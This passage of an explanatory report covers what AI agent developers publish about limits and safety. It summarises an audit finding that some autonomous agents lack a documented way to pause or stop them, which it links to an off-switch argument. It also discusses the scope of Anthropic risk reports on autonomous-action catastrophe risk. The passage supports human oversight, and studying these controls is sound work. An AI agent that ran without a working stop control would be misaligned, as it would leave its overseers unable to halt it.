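A buyer who wants to know a product's limits will often find little published information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had their own system card, a published account of how the developer tested the agent and what it found. The others had at best documents about the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and instructions that turn a model into an agent. The researchers recorded what companies had published up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so where they found nothing, a company may have done the work and kept it private.

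One of their findings matters for the off-switch theorem. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can run without supervision had none. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If a manager can cancel one booking only by also shutting down the agents that pay the invoices, the manager doesn't have the switch that the theorem assumes.

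HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of two parties who can't fully see each other's work, since the platform can't anticipate every setting and the customer can't inspect the model. Buyers most need a limits statement for this kind of product, which is also the hardest kind to write one for.

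Some developers publish explicit boundaries. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model's autonomous actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is very low but not negligible. The introduction limits this claim to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes cases in which people's deliberate wrongdoing plays a central role. A company worried that its staff will use an assistant against customers therefore can't rely on that conclusion. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also ends with a section on its conclusion and scope of applicability.

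The boundary in time also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15. He thinks a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long. A deployer who reads the report in December is relying on information from July or earlier, and may be using an AI model that did not exist then.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for some of the same information. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. This chapter applies to models, not the systems companies build with them. Even so, developers who sign it agree that their risk assessments should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate the model. They also agree to consider the people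 it is likely to affect. Whenever they revise their safety framework, they must add a changelog that explains how and why.

That changelog records a developer's general procedures for managing severe, large-scale risks. It won't show that the Mill Street office has run out of meeting rooms, so the office has to record that itself.
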